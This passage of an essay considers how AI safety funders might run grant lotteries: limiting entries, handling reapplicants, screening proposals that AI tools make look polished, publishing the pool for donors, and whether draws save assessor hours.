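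Applicants could also raise their odds by entering many times. Someone with five applications in a pool where each has a one-in-three chance would have an 87 percent chance of winning at least once. The grantmaking.ai round allowed several applications from one account, which is harmless when reviewers choose the winners but would be a mistake in a lottery. A fund could accept one application per person, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund does for its main round.

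The fund also needs a rule for people who reapply. Someone who loses a draw has already passed the screen, so making them start again would be wasteful. But if losers could keep re-entering, old applications would gradually fill the pool, and a person who entered three such draws would have a 70 percent chance of winning at least one. The fund could enter losers in one more draw automatically, and make people who failed the screen wait until they had something new to show.

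Funders should be careful about limiting applications to people with a track record. In *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026) simulated limits on who may submit papers to machine-learning conferences. One rule, modelled on a real one, restricted authors who had never had a paper accepted. It blocked fewer than 4 percent of papers and didn't improve the selection. Newcomers made up about 29 percent of the authors but led 76 percent of the blocked papers. A limit of two papers per lead author saved 24 percent of the reviewing hours, but also removed about 6 percent of the best papers. These results come from a model of conferences, not grants, but a track-record rule in AI safety would favour the people grantmakers already know.

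The other obvious remedy is a stricter screen, but screening on written proposals alone is getting harder. *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* reports that only about 5 percent of proposals now fall below a quality threshold of 70 percent, compared with about 20 percent in earlier years. It argues that, because of AI, the form of a proposal no longer reflects its scientific substance, and suggests lotteries as one response. But if reviewers can't distinguish good science from good prose, the pool will fill with polished applications of little value. In the invented round, rejecting only 5 percent of applications would leave 102 in the pool and reduce each one's chance from 33 to 20 percent.

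The screen should therefore rely on things that are harder to fake, such as earlier work or a short interview. In the grantmaking.ai round, people who wanted to change career were judged partly by what they had already done. Judging earlier work again favours people who have some to show, and an interview gives the interviewer's taste more influence over the result. A very strict screen also gives more power to whoever runs it, which is another reason to have two people run it.

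### What to tell donors

Donors often want to know why a fund chose each project, and "it won a draw" sounds like a poor answer on its own. A fund that uses a draw can also publish the assessors' reasons for admitting each winner to the pool, and add that the winner had a 32 percent chance of being drawn. It can't explain why one project won and a similar one lost, but for projects close to the bar, an ordinary explanation of that may have little value.

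The fund should publish the rule before it accepts applications, as the Templeton foundation did, so that nobody can change the piles' sizes to suit a favourite. Before the draw, it should publish the list of projects in the pool. Anyone could then check that the winners came from that list and see whether a certain kind of work never reached it. This might reassure outsiders who suspect that grants go to friends. Some applicants will have good reasons for privacy, especially those working on security or biological risks. For them, the fund could publish a number and a broad category instead of a name.

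A public pool would also let donors fund applicants who lost the draw. Donors would choose by their own tastes, but there would be many of them, and none would control the fund's own 32 awards.

Donors who refuse to support certain work can have it excluded in the eligibility rules, and grantmakers already have to respect such limits. But if a donor insists on approving every winner, the draw no longer protects applicants from that donor's preferences.

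### Can a draw make up for a lack of staff?

The former Coefficient grantmaker's account suggests that AI safety funders lose fundable proposals because they have too few people to assess them. FAR.AI, a research organisation that has also made grants with $12 million from Coefficient, says on its *Grantmaking* page that it considered only researchers nominated by experts because it had limited capacity to evaluate. That saves time, but people the experts don't know can't apply.

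A draw can save time if the fund doesn't fully investigate the projects in the pool. Suppose a first reading takes two hours and a full investigation takes 15. Reading all 120 applications and investigating the 72 that the officer doesn't reject would take 1,320 hours. With the two-assessor rule, the first readings take 240 hours and the second readings 120. If the fund then spends five hours on legal and financial checks for each of the 32 winners, the total is 520 hours.

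The real saving would probably be smaller. The part-time manager argued that grantmakers shouldn't spend long on marginal applications, because more work rarely changes the decision, and many of them already follow that advice. The fund would also know less about the projects it paid for.

Applicants could do some of the reading. In the design that Arbuzov and colleagues recommend for conferences, an AI first sends back papers with basic errors, and authors then sort short summaries of one another's work in random sets of ten. Twenty people read each summary, so no single reader decides the result. For 120 grant applications, each applicant would do two sorts of about an hour each. But applicants for the same money have a reason to mark down good rivals, and if they all favour fashionable topics, applications on those topics will rank higher.

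If staff can't read every application, the fund could use the draw to decide which ones they read. Suppose they have time for 60 of the 120 applications. If they choose the 60 themselves, they will tend to pick familiar names and subjects, and the rest may wait until the applicants give up. A random reading order would give every application the same chance of a proper assessment. It wouldn't need a screen or any change in how the fund makes decisions, so it may be the easiest kind of draw for an AI safety funder to adopt.

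A draw wouldn't help much if the main shortage is of people to find and plan new projects. At most, a draw that takes little staff time might let Coefficient reopen its paused call for AI governance proposals without taking many grantmakers away from that work.

But for a large funder with plenty of money and too few staff, it would be simpler to fund the whole pool. In the first version of the invented round, 40 fundable applications lose the draw. Funding them all at $50,000 each would cost $2 million, or 0.2 percent of the $1 billion that Coefficient expects to give in 2026. If those projects are good enough to enter a draw, Coefficient would need a reason not to fund them. A small fund with $1 million to spend can't fund them all, so it has a better case for drawing lots.
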